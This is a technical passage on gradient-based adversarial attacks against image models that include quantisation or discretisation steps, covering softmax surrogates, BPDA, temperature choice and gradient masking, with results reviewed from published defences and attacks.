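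The identity cannot work when the process moves pixels. Xu, Szyller and colleagues faced this problem in the driving simulator CARLA, where they altered a rectangular picture in a street scene to confuse a detector of vehicles and pedestrians. The simulator draws the picture at an angle and a different size, so a pixel in the file has no fixed counterpart on the screen. They kept the simulator in the forward pass and replaced it on the backward pass with a perspective transformation, which puts each pixel in the right place but ignores light and weather. Over 20 scenes, the attack lowered the detector's average precision from 43.29% to 4.22% at a budget of 8/255. An attack without the simulator in its forward pass lowered it only to 38.73%, even with no limit on how much it could change the picture.

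## Replacing a nearest-codeword choice with a softmax

The identity function is a good surrogate for rounding because the levels are evenly spaced and the rounded value stays close to the input. The codewords in a learned codebook are dense in some regions and sparse in others, so the lookup may move an input a long way, and the input reaches a new codeword much sooner in some directions than in others. Replacing the lookup with a softmax over the codewords gives the attacker a surrogate whose derivative depends on the codewords' positions.

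### Soft assignment and its derivative

Take an input $z$, codewords $e_1,\dots,e_K$ and a temperature $T>0$. Soft assignment gives codeword $j$ the weight

$$w_j(z) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-e_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert z-e_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

and outputs the weighted average of the codewords:

$$s(z) = \sum_j w_j(z)\, e_j$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the nearest codeword has the largest weight. As $T$ approaches zero, that weight approaches one and $s(z)$ approaches the hard lookup $q(z)$. Agustsson, Mentzer and colleagues (2017) trained image-compression networks with this relaxation in *Soft-to-Hard Vector Quantization for End-to-End Learning Compressible Representations*. They raised $1/T$, which they call $\sigma$, during training so that the assignment gradually hardened.

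To find the derivative, start with the logarithm of one weight:

$$\nabla_z \ln w_j = -\frac{2}{T}(z-e_j) + \frac{2}{T}\sum_k w_k (z-e_k) = \frac{2}{T}(e_j - s)$$

The input $z$ cancels, so a weight grows when $z$ moves in the direction from the current average $s$ to that codeword. Multiplying by $w_j$ gives the gradient of the weight itself, and summing over the codewords gives the Jacobian of the output:

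$$J_s = \frac{2}{T}\sum_j w_j\,(e_j-s)(e_j-s)^\top$$

The sum is the covariance matrix of the codewords under the weights, which describes how they spread around their average $s$. If $v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the quantiser's output, the attacker moves $z$ along $J_s v = \frac{2}{T}\sum_j w_j (e_j-s)(e_j-s)^\top v$. The factor $(e_j-s)^\top v$ is an estimate of how the loss would change if the output moved from the average to codeword $j$. The input therefore moves towards codewords that should raise the loss and away from those that should lower it, and codewords with tiny weights have little effect.

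If only two codewords $a$ and $b$ have noticeable weights, the Jacobian is $\frac{2}{T}w_a w_b(a-b)(a-b)^\top$. For any $v$, the gradient is therefore parallel to $a-b$, the direction of the shortest path across the border between their cells. It is strongest on the border, where both weights are one half. Deep inside a cell, one weight is close to one, so the covariance is close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. The temperature therefore matters a great deal.

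Because $J_s$ is a positive multiple of a covariance matrix, $v^\top J_s v$ is never negative. The surrogate can therefore shrink or turn the gradient but, like the identity, cannot reverse it. It is close to the identity when the codewords fill the space evenly and lie close together compared with $\sqrt{T}$. The weights then resemble a normal distribution with variance $T/2$ in every direction, and $\frac{2}{T}\cdot\frac{T}{2}=1$. An attacker who uses the identity is assuming a codebook of this kind.

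### When the identity picks the wrong direction

Suppose a defence replaces every colour pixel with the nearer of two greys, $(0.2,0.2,0.2)$ and $(0.6,0.6,0.6)$. Which grey is nearer depends only on the mean of the three channels, with the border at 0.4. The attacker has a budget of 8/255 and starts from a pixel at $(0.42,0.38,0.36)$, whose mean is 0.387. The gradient of the network's loss at the darker grey is $v=(0.5,0.4,-0.6)$. Its entries add up to 0.3, so switching to the lighter grey should raise the loss by about $0.4\times0.3=0.12$.

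With $T=0.05$, the two weights are 0.65 and 0.35, and all nine entries of $J_s$ are 1.45. The softmax gradient is 0.43 in every channel, while the identity approximation returns $v$ unchanged.

| Surrogate | Gradient | Pixel after a step of 8/255 | Mean | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (0.5, 0.4, −0.6) | (0.451, 0.411, 0.329) | 0.397 | Darker grey |
| Softmax | (0.43, 0.43, 0.43) | (0.451, 0.411, 0.391) | 0.418 | Lighter grey |

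The identity approximation lowers the third channel because the network would respond to a darker third channel. The quantiser can't darken that channel without darkening the others, so lowering it loses two thirds of the budget's possible effect. More steps would not help, because the signs of $v$ stay the same until the output changes.

This advantage disappears when the defence rounds each channel separately. The Jacobian is then diagonal with positive entries, so multiplying by it doesn't change the sign of any gradient entry, and PGD uses only the signs. The softmax and the identity therefore produce the same PGD steps, unless the softmax derivative underflows to zero. The difference returns when a network comes before the quantiser, because each pixel's gradient then sums contributions from many quantised features, and the relative sizes of those contributions can decide its sign.

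### Soft or hard on the forward pass

An attacker can use the softmax only on the backward pass, as in BPDA, and keep the hard lookup on the forward pass. The attacker can also use the softmax in both passes during the search, then restore the lookup for the final test. The same two options exist in training. According to *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), Agustsson and colleagues used the soft version in both passes, and Mentzer and colleagues later simplified the method by keeping real quantisation on the forward pass and fixing $\sigma$ at a constant, usually 1.

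With the hard lookup in the forward pass, the loss is accurate but flat inside each cell. The network's gradient $v$ is also constant there, so the attack climbs $v^\top s(z)$, a linear estimate of how the loss changes from the current codeword. This estimate can be wrong for a distant codeword. If it is, $v$ may change sign after the input crosses into that codeword's cell and push the input back, and the attack can repeat this for as long as it runs.

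If the softmax is used in both the forward and backward passes, the attacker gets the exact gradient of a smooth loss and can track the loss as it rises. But the rest of the model then receives averages of codewords, which the real quantiser never outputs. An input halfway between two codewords may fool the network because the softmax outputs their midpoint, even though neither codeword would fool it alone. The attack therefore succeeds only if the final input still fools the model with the nearest-codeword lookup restored. Lowering the softmax temperature brings the smoothed model closer to the real one but weakens the gradient.

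Zhang and Liang (2019) tested their own defence in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*. The defence adds Gaussian noise to an image, picks five colours from the noisy pixels as codewords, and replaces every pixel with the nearest codeword. They ran PGD on a soft version, which uses a softmax to choose codewords, and then tested the resulting images on both the soft version and the original defence. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten PGD steps, averaging over 100 random draws at each step.

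| Budget | Undefended | Soft version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 16.0% | 60.7% | 56.0% |
| 2/255 | 6.0% | 48.3% | 46.0% |
| 4/255 | 2.3% | 28.3% | 29.4% |

If the attack had exploited blended colours that the hard version never produces, the hard version should have been much more accurate than the soft one. It was slightly less accurate at two budgets and about one percentage point more accurate at the third. So the adversarial examples transferred well, but Zhang and Liang did not attack the hard version with BPDA, which might have found more of them. They proved a lower bound on the defence's accuracy, but on ImageNet the bound is informative only for budgets below 0.1/255. At 1/255, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 56%.

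### Gumbel-softmax for random choices

Some systems draw a codeword at random, choosing codeword $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of methods for turning images, sound and video into tokens, list Gumbel-softmax as a standard way to pass gradients through such a draw:

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\ln\pi + g}{\tau}\right), \qquad g_k = -\ln(-\ln u_k)$$

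Each $u_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Adding the noise $g$ to the log-probabilities and taking the largest entry gives an exact random draw from $\pi$. The softmax smoothly approximates taking the largest entry, so for any fixed $g$ the output has a derivative with respect to $\pi$. An attacker can average this gradient over several draws of $g$, as in EOT. If the real system always picks the nearest codeword, there is little reason to add the noise, because it makes the gradient more variable without matching any randomness in the target.

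### Thermometer encoding

An early dispute over a defence depended on the choice between these methods. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that their encoding, combined with adversarial training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16% under the strongest white-box attack then known. For a pixel value $x$ and $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the code is 1 if $x>k/l$ and 0 otherwise.

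Their attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), relaxes the choice of level in both the forward and backward passes. For every pixel value, it keeps an adjustable score for each level within the budget. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network receives the weighted average of the levels' codes. The attack takes gradient steps on the scores while lowering the softmax temperature, then selects the highest-scoring level for each pixel. Unlike soft assignment, it computes the weights from free scores instead of distances.

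Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, with this surrogate:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1)$$

They state that rounding $\hat\tau$ down gives the real encoding, but this appears to be a misprint. For $x=0.66$ and ten levels, the entries of $\hat\tau$ are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding down makes every entry zero. Rounding up gives 1111110000, which matches the definition and the code they print for 0.66, so a reimplementation should round up. The error doesn't affect the surrogate's derivative.

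At a budget of 0.031, the two attacks left these robust accuracies:

| Model | LS-PGA | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| With adversarial training on LS-PGA examples | 80% | 30% |

Even at a perturbation limit of 0.015, BPDA reduced the first model's accuracy to 1%. The second model was less accurate under attack than a model adversarially trained without the encoding, which kept 47%. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training on examples from a weak attack, which did not prepare the model for a stronger one.

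BPDA did better even though its derivative is crude. At $x=0.66$, the surrogate has slope one for the six entries that are on and slope zero for the others. The attacker's gradient therefore includes the first entry, which is far from switching off, and omits the seventh, which is the next to switch on. LS-PGA has an exact gradient, but for a network that receives blended codes. This suggests that keeping the real encoding in the forward pass mattered more than the quality of the derivative, although the attacks also differ in other ways that the experiment did not separate. It would also explain why using $\hat\tau$ in both passes did so much worse, because the network would receive 0.06 where the real encoding gives it 1.

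### Pixel discretisation with a codebook

Thermometer levels are the same for every dataset. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether codewords chosen to fit the data would make a stronger defence. They attacked with BPDA, using this softmax as the surrogate:

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^k c_t\, e^{-\alpha\lVert x-c_t\rVert}}{\sum_{t=1}^k e^{-\alpha\lVert x-c_t\rVert}}$$

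The codewords are $c_1,\dots,c_k$. The steepness $\alpha$ was 10 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.1 for the other datasets. Because the exponent contains the distance rather than its square, the Jacobian is $\alpha$ times the covariance between the codewords and the unit vectors pointing towards them. If the input is a single number beyond the outermost codeword, the gradient is exactly zero because all the unit vectors are equal. Evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 avoid this, but a codebook taken from data may not.

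They built codebooks in three ways. The simplest used $k$ evenly spaced levels in each channel. The second took the most common pixel value in the training images as a codeword, removed every pixel within a distance $r$ of it, and repeated. The third used k-medoids, a clustering algorithm that picks existing pixel values as cluster centres. These are the results for evenly spaced levels in front of naturally trained classifiers, which are trained without adversarial examples. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

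| Dataset | Budget | Steps | Levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy without discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 77.18% | 38.07% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 40 | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 4.20% |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 40 | 8 | 95.06% | 18.28% | 7.83% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 1 | 8 | 88.10% | 30.80% | 27.50% |

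On CIFAR-10, using eight levels lowered clean accuracy by 11 points and raised robust accuracy by 5 points at a quarter of the usual budget. Codebooks fitted to the data did no better. With 300 colours, the counting method retained 7.60% accuracy and k-medoids retained 8.56%. The codewords chosen by counting lay along the line of greys, as in the two-grey example, so they represented strong colours badly.

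The ImageNet comparison is weak because the attack took only one step. The undefended classifier's accuracy should have fallen close to zero, but it was still 27.5%. Zhang and Liang used the same type of network on images from the same competition, and ten steps at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 16.0%. The extra 3.3 points with discretisation might disappear under a longer attack.

If the attack took ordinary sign steps, the softmax had no effect on the figures in the table. Evenly spaced levels treat each channel separately, so using the identity instead would have given the same steps. The softmax could make a difference only for the colour codebooks, where the three channels share one choice of codeword.

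One result is a partial exception to the general pattern of failure. When Chen and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier on images with only two levels per channel, it kept 46.44% accuracy under attack and 80.38% on clean images. Some of that robustness may be real, because with two levels the attack can change a value only if it lies within 2/255 of the threshold at 0.5. If values were evenly spread, this would apply to about 48 of the 3,072 values in an image. However, clean accuracy fell by 15 points, and the attack's perturbation budget was small.

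### Why handwritten digits are easier to defend

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to how the pixels cluster. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. When the codewords are near 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can change the output only for pixels between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. They calculate that about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median image can change codeword, so there are about $2^{47}$ possible outputs.

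CIFAR-10 has about four million distinct colours and no clear gaps between them. To preserve accuracy, the designer needs many codewords close together, so many pixels lie near a border. With 300 codewords, the median image has about $300^{276}$ possible outputs. A naturally trained classifier changes its label after very small changes to its input, so at least one of these outputs is very likely to fool it. Fewer codewords reduce the attacker's options but put images of different classes into the same cells.

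They also prove that discretisation works in an idealised case. Suppose that the true codewords are at least $\Gamma$ apart, that natural noise moves each pixel by at most $\Gamma/8$, and that the defence's codewords are within $\nu$ of the true ones, where $\nu<\Gamma/16$. An attacker with a budget of $5\nu$ can then move a pixel at most $\Gamma/8+6\nu$ from its own codeword, which is less than $\Gamma/2$. Every other codeword is more than $\Gamma/2$ away, so the discretised output does not change. The classifier only has to tolerate the codeword error of $\nu$, a fifth of the attacker's budget.

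The same reasoning gives a certificate, a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a particular image:

1. For each pixel, find the distance $d$ to its nearest codeword.
2. List every codeword closer than $d+2\varepsilon$. An attacker can move the pixel at most ε away from its nearest codeword and at most ε towards another, so no codeword outside the list can become the nearest.
3. Run the classifier on every image that combines the listed codewords. If it labels all of them correctly, the image is certified.

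The procedure needs no gradient, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. Its cost doubles with every pixel that has two possible codewords. Chen and colleagues gave up on an image when the number of combinations exceeded a limit between $2^{25}$ and $2^{30}$, and counted it as uncertified. They tested 10,000 MNIST images:

| Budget | Certified | Some combination misclassified | Too many combinations |
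|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At 0.1, this beat the previous best certified accuracy that they cite, 94.18%. Zhang and Liang cite 97.7% for a later method. The classifier appears to be the adversarially trained one, because its 98.1% accuracy at zero budget matches that model's clean accuracy. At 0.3, the adversarially trained model kept 97.24% accuracy under BPDA, so its true robust accuracy is between 4.31% and 97.24%. The gap is wide mainly because there were too many combinations to check.

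The naturally trained model's 75.39% at the same budget is not certified. Each image has around 47 two-way choices, so an evaluator could test that figure without a surrogate by flipping one pixel at a time and keeping the flips that raise the loss.

### Attacking image search

Large image-search systems often use codebooks too, storing each picture as a short code computed by product quantisation. A network turns the picture into a feature vector, and the system cuts the vector into $M$ parts and replaces each part with the nearest codeword from that part's own small codebook. Symmetric search also quantises the query, while asymmetric search compares the query's unquantised features with the stored codes.

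Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Product Quantization Network for Image Retrieval*, altered query pictures so that the search returned unrelated images. They computed a soft probability for each codeword $c_{mk}$ from its inner product with the matching part $\hat z_m$ of the altered query's features:

$$\hat p_{mk} = \frac{e^{\langle \hat z_m, c_{mk}\rangle}}{\sum_{k'} e^{\langle \hat z_m, c_{mk'}\rangle}}$$

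They did not form a weighted average of codewords or pass anything through the quantiser. The attack takes its loss directly from the probabilities, so no hard step lies on the backward path. One version lowers the probability of the codeword that the clean query had selected. Feng and colleagues argue that this often moves the query only to a neighbouring codeword that means almost the same thing. Their second version therefore pushes the whole distribution away from the clean one, by minimising

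$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m\sum_k p_{mk}\ln\hat p_{mk}$$

where $p_{mk}$ are the clean query's probabilities. The derivative with respect to $\hat z_m$ is $\sum_k p_{mk}c_{mk}-\sum_k\hat p_{mk}c_{mk}$, the clean soft output minus the altered one. Minimising the loss therefore drives the soft output away from its clean value. At the clean query the two are equal and the gradient is zero, so an attacker has to start from a randomly perturbed picture.

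The baseline ignored the codebook and pushed the features as far as possible from their clean values. All attacks used five PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The scores below are for a search system built on the AlexNet network with 16-bit codes. They are mean average precision, which is high when relevant images rank ahead of irrelevant ones. NUS-WIDE is a collection of web photographs with several labels each.

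| Dataset and search | Clean query | Features only | Selected codeword | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 81.0% | 27.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 81.3% | 25.3% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| NUS-WIDE, symmetric | 65.7% | 47.7% | 31.5% | 28.9% |
| NUS-WIDE, asymmetric | 66.2% | 46.5% | 30.3% | 28.2% |

A random ranking would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, so the best attacks left the search almost useless. Most of the gain over the baseline came from using the codebook, and attacking the whole distribution added a further 0.1 to 2.6 points in these four cases.

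The asymmetric results complicate the explanation. In asymmetric search the system never quantises the query, so no hard step blocks the gradient, yet the soft probabilities helped about as much as in symmetric search. They seem to help mainly by providing a better objective, because the codewords mark the directions in which stored images differ. The comparison also does not include a straight-through attack on the quantised distance, so it does not show that a softmax works better than the identity for this task.

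The relaxation was also very flat. The features have unit length, so the inner products lie between −1 and 1, and no codeword's probability can be more than about 7.4 times another's. An attack this smooth cannot depend much on the exact borders between cells, which fits Feng and colleagues' results with different codebooks. On CIFAR-10, symmetric search with 36-bit codes scored 17.0% on queries built against the 16-bit codebook and 17.2% on queries built against its own. The attack weakened much more when the network changed. A VGG16 system scored 64.5% on queries built against a ResNet-18 system, compared with 83.6% on clean queries.

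## Setting the steepness of the relaxation

The relaxation in Feng and colleagues' attack on image search was so flat that the exact borders between cells hardly affected it. A softmax steep enough to copy the nearest-codeword lookup almost perfectly has almost no gradient, like the lookup itself. The attacker has to choose a temperature between these extremes.

### One input at four temperatures

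Take the codewords 0 and 1 and the input $x=0.3$. The squared distances are 0.09 and 0.49. The soft output $s$ equals the weight of codeword 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.4/T}}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dx} = \frac{2}{T}\,s(1-s)$$

The real quantiser outputs 0.

| Temperature | Soft output | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | about $4\times10^{-18}$ | about $10^{-15}$ |

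At a temperature of 1, the derivative is healthy, but the rest of the model would receive 0.40 instead of 0. At 0.01, the output is right and the derivative has practically gone. The derivative is largest somewhere in between. To find where, write $m$ for the distance from the input to the border at 0.5, which is 0.2 in this example. The derivative is then

$$\frac{ds}{dx} = \frac{1}{2T\cosh^2(m/T)}$$

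Lowering $T$ increases the factor $1/2T$, but it also increases $\cosh^2(m/T)$, which grows exponentially once $T$ is smaller than $m$. The derivative peaks where $(m/T)\tanh(m/T)=1/2$, which gives $T\approx1.3m$. For codewords a distance $D$ apart, the same calculation gives $T\approx1.3Dm$. The best temperature is therefore proportional to the input's distance from the border, and no single value suits every input:

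| Distance to border | Derivative at T = 1 | At T = 0.1 | At T = 0.01 | Temperature with the largest derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.95 | 21 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.1 | $4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.007 | $4\times10^{-33}$ | 0.52 |

### What sign steps forgive

Because PGD discards gradient size, a derivative of $10^{-15}$ moves a separately quantised pixel as far as a derivative of 1. The temperature therefore affects the backward pass only when it makes a derivative so small that the computer rounds it to exactly zero.

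How soon this happens depends on the implementation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$, so a softmax weight becomes zero when its exponent falls below about −104. For the input 0.3, this happens at temperatures under 0.004. In the 16-bit half-precision format, the smallest positive number is about $6\times10^{-8}$, and the weight is zero at a temperature of 0.01. Sigmoid and tanh functions fail earlier because software usually computes their derivatives from their outputs, as $s(1-s)$ and $1-s^2$. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once its argument passes about 17, and a tanh once its argument passes about 9. The derivative is then exactly zero, and it stays zero even if the loss is multiplied by a large constant.

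Gradient sizes do matter when a network comes before the quantiser and each pixel affects many features. At a temperature of 0.01, a feature 0.01 from its border has about 50 million times as much weight in the gradient as one 0.1 away. A few features near their borders then determine the gradient's sign at every pixel, even if the attacker could easily push many others across. At a temperature of 0.1 the ratio is 2.4, and at 1 the two features have almost equal weight.

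This suggests a starting value for $T$. Suppose that the attacker can move a feature by at most $r$, estimated by running an attack that ignores the quantiser and measuring how far the features move. With $T=1.3Dr$, the derivative for a feature at distance $r$ from the border is 1.7 times smaller than for one on the border, and at distance $4r$ it is about 120 times smaller. The gradient then comes mostly from borders that the attack can reach. This rule follows from the formula for two codewords, not from an experiment, so it is only a starting point for a search.

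### Temperature has no meaning without a scale

The softmax depends on distance divided by temperature, so an attacker can't interpret a temperature without knowing the units of the distance. For example, Chen and colleagues used a steepness of 10 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 relaxation is a hundred times gentler only if both distances are in the same units.

They state that their MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1. Their CIFAR-10 pixels must run from 0 to 255, because the budgets are 2 and 8 and the codewords are at least 16 apart. A steepness of 0.1 per grey level is 25.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, so on that scale the CIFAR-10 relaxation was about 2.5 times as steep as the MNIST one.

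Steepness multiplied by the distance between neighbouring codewords is a better measure, because it doesn't depend on the units. For MNIST, with codewords near 0 and 1, the product is about 10. For the CIFAR-10 colours, with neighbouring codewords as little as 16 apart, it can be as low as 1.6, so the CIFAR-10 relaxation was up to six times gentler relative to its codebook.

Copying a steepness setting from one pixel scale to another can ruin an attack. With a steepness of 10 on pixels from 0 to 255, any grey more than about five levels from a border gets a derivative of exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. With a steepness of 0.1 on pixels from 0 to 1, no codeword's weight can exceed another's by more than about 19%, so the gradient reflects the whole codebook instead of the few codewords within reach. When the softmax uses squared distances, as in the worked example, converting the temperature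 between these scales means multiplying or dividing it by $255^2$, or 65,025.

Published temperatures vary widely for this reason. *IDKM* (Jaffe, Singh and Bullo, 2023) compresses networks by clustering their weights, using a softmax with a temperature of 0.0005. That temperature would make the softmax extremely steep for pixel values from 0 to 1, but network weights are usually small and close together.

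### A steep relaxation as a defence

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?*, defended a classifier by training it on images with random noise and putting a steep soft quantiser in front of it. The quantiser is differentiable everywhere except at the joins between its pieces, so an attacker can run PGD through it without any error or warning. For CIFAR-10, it approximates rounding to three levels using sigmoids with a steepness of 100 per grey level, or 25,500 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

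Its borders lie at 63.75 and 191.25 on the 0 to 255 scale. Every whole-number pixel value is at least a quarter of a grey level from a border, and at that distance the derivative has fallen to less than a ten-billionth of its peak. The budgets below are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD through the quantiser | Accuracy when the attack replaces it with the identity |
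|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.49% | 87.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.01% | 34.43% |
| ImageNet | 32.58% | 22.58% |

On CIFAR-10, 44 points of apparent robustness came from the steepness alone. The remaining 34.43% is probably too high as well. Zheng and colleagues call the second attack BPDA, but they describe building the adversarial images on the classifier without the quantiser, so they used the identity in both passes. Keeping the quantiser in the forward pass might have lowered the figure further.

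An evaluator who makes the relaxation of a hard step too steep accidentally creates the same gradient masking. The attack still runs, some gradients are nonzero, and the robust accuracy looks good.

### Annealing and per-input temperatures

Researchers who train quantised networks have studied the trade-off more systematically than those who attack them. Kim, Lee and Ham (2021), in *Distance-aware Quantization*, trained a 20-layer network with one-bit weights and activations on CIFAR-10. Their relaxation is a softmax over the two nearest levels, with an extra factor that favours the nearer one. They trained with several fixed values of steepness (which they call temperature) and tested each network with both the relaxation and real rounding.

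| Steepness | Accuracy with the relaxation | Accuracy with real rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.7% | 13.5% |
| 8 | 86.0% | 48.8% |
| 12 | 80.8% | 69.9% |
| 24 | 63.8% | 59.6% |
| Set per input | 85.8% | 85.8% |

The gentlest relaxation produced the best soft network, but with real rounding that network did little better than guessing, which would score 10%. At a steepness of 24, the soft and rounded versions nearly agreed, but training had gone badly because the gradients were weak. With real rounding, the best fixed steepness was 12, which still scored 16 points lower than setting the steepness for each input.

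The first row describes the training version of a problem that also occurs in attacks, where the attack succeeds only on blended codewords. An attacker who keeps the hard step in the forward pass avoids this problem and can therefore use a less steep relaxation.

Annealing starts with a gentle relaxation and steepens it during the run. The early steps have useful gradients, and the later ones use a model close to the real one. However, the last steps have the same vanishing gradients as a steep fixed setting. Kim and colleagues reached 72.2% by raising the steepness from 2 to 48, compared with 81.7% for real rounding in the forward pass and the relaxation's derivative in the backward pass.

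That matters less in an attack, which can keep the best image it finds at any step. Buckman and colleagues' LS-PGA used annealing and was much weaker than BPDA, but the two attacks differed in too many other ways to conclude that annealing was the cause.

Kim and colleagues' own method sets the steepness of each input to

$$\beta^* = \frac{\gamma}{\lvert \text{score}(\text{lower level})-\text{score}(\text{upper level})\rvert}$$

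where a level's score rises as the input gets closer to it. Near a border the scores are similar, so the steepness is high. Far from a border it is low. The difference between the exponents is therefore always $\gamma$, which they set to 2 after a search, and the nearer level always gets a weight of 0.88. They then rescale the output so that it equals real rounding exactly.

For the two-codeword softmax in the worked example, this rule gives $T=m$ and a derivative of $0.21/m$. The largest derivative possible at any temperature is $0.224/m$, so the rule comes within about 6% of the maximum for every input. Under this rule, an input 0.01 from its border gets 40 times the derivative of one 0.4 away. At a fixed temperature of 0.01, that ratio is more than $10^{33}$.

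The method of Kim and colleagues probably still has a mismatch between the forward and backward passes, although they say that using the same function in both avoids it. The output equals real rounding, whose derivative is zero, and the gradient is nonzero only because they treat $\beta^*$ as a constant on the backward pass. The method is in effect BPDA with a surrogate that changes from input to input. Its 4.1-point advantage over the 81.7% version therefore comes from a better backward rule, which an attacker could use without changing the forward pass. The extra computation added about 3% to the time per training step.

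These are all training results, and Kim and colleagues ran no attacks. In an attack, the rule could help mainly when a network comes before the quantiser.

Scaling the temperature by a typical distance is simpler. *OBoW* (Gidaris, Bursuc and colleagues, 2020), a method for learning image features without labels, multiplies a base temperature by a running average of the squared distance from each feature to its nearest codeword. It does this because the features grow or shrink during training, which changes all the distances. No gradient passes through its softmax, which only produces training targets, so the paper supports scaling the temperature this way but provides little evidence about gradient quality.

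If the target's codebook is fixed, an attacker can measure the average distance from ordinary inputs to their nearest codewords once. Scaling the temperature by this average lets the same setting work across pixel scales, but the average can mislead when inputs cluster tightly around codewords. On MNIST, for example, the average distance is tiny, so the relaxation becomes very steep even though the cell boundary is far away. The difference between the squared distances to the nearest and second-nearest codewords is a safer basis for scaling, because it measures how far an input is from changing cells.

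### Temperature scaling in attacks on binary networks

The best measurements of temperature in an attack concern a different softmax, the one that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities before the loss. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) studied networks whose weights are all −1 or +1 in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*. Quantised weights don't block an attack's gradient, because the attack keeps them fixed. But on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, PGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 to zero and that of the binary version only to 26.98%. With twenty random restarts, the binary network's accuracy was still 17.91%.

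They traced the difference to the loss. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the scores, $p$ the probabilities and $y$ a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, multiplying the scores by a positive number $\beta$ gives the gradient

$$\nabla_x \ell = \beta\, J^\top (p(\beta)-y)$$

The scaling doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the model's labels stay the same. A binary network often produces scores so far apart that $p$ rounds to exactly $y$, which makes the gradient zero. Gupta and Ajanthan's measurements on 500 correctly classified images suggest that this happened to about a fifth of them, assuming that saturation removes an image's whole gradient at once. They also tried many step sizes, but none brought the accuracy to zero, because multiplying a zero gradient by a larger step size still gives zero.

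They chose $\beta$ in two ways. Network Jacobian Scaling sets it to the inverse of the average singular value of $J$, so that the network neither stretches nor shrinks a typical signal, and then adjusts it if the correct class's probability is still within 0.01 of 1. Hessian Norm Scaling tries 100 values for each image and keeps the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to changes in the input. They tested both with the same 20 steps of PGD:

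| Network | Ordinary PGD | Jacobian scaling | Hessian scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, binary weights | 43.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

A badly chosen temperature weakened the attack on an adversarially trained binary network. Accuracy was 41.34% under ordinary PGD, 54.22% with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, and 40.76% and 40.67% with the two scaling methods. A gentle softmax can weaken the attack even though PGD ignores gradient size. By the formula, the ten probabilities become equal as $\beta$ approaches zero, so the attack pushes up all nine wrong classes at once instead of concentrating on the most likely one.

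Gupta and Ajanthan also varied $\rho$, the smallest allowed gap between the correct class's probability and 1, and set $\beta$ for each image accordingly. A larger $\rho$ makes the softmax gentler.

| ρ | Binary network | Adversarially trained binary network | Adversarially trained ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-15}$ | 9.61% | 40.66% | 48.18% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.04% | 40.01% | 47.66% |
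| $10^{-5}$ | 0.00% | 40.04% | 48.00% |
| 0.1 | 0.00% | 45.09% | 53.09% |
| 0.5 | 0.00% | 49.72% | 57.57% |

The attack worked well on all three networks for values of $\rho$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, so the attacker doesn't need to find an exact optimum. But the relaxation can be too steep or too gentle, and an attacker who tests only the undefended binary network would never notice that it can be too gentle.

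An attacker can also avoid this softmax by computing the loss from differences between scores. PGD with this loss reduced accuracy to 0.00% on the ResNet-18 with binary weights. When the activations were binary too, accuracy was 4.57% with this loss and 0.03% with Jacobian scaling.

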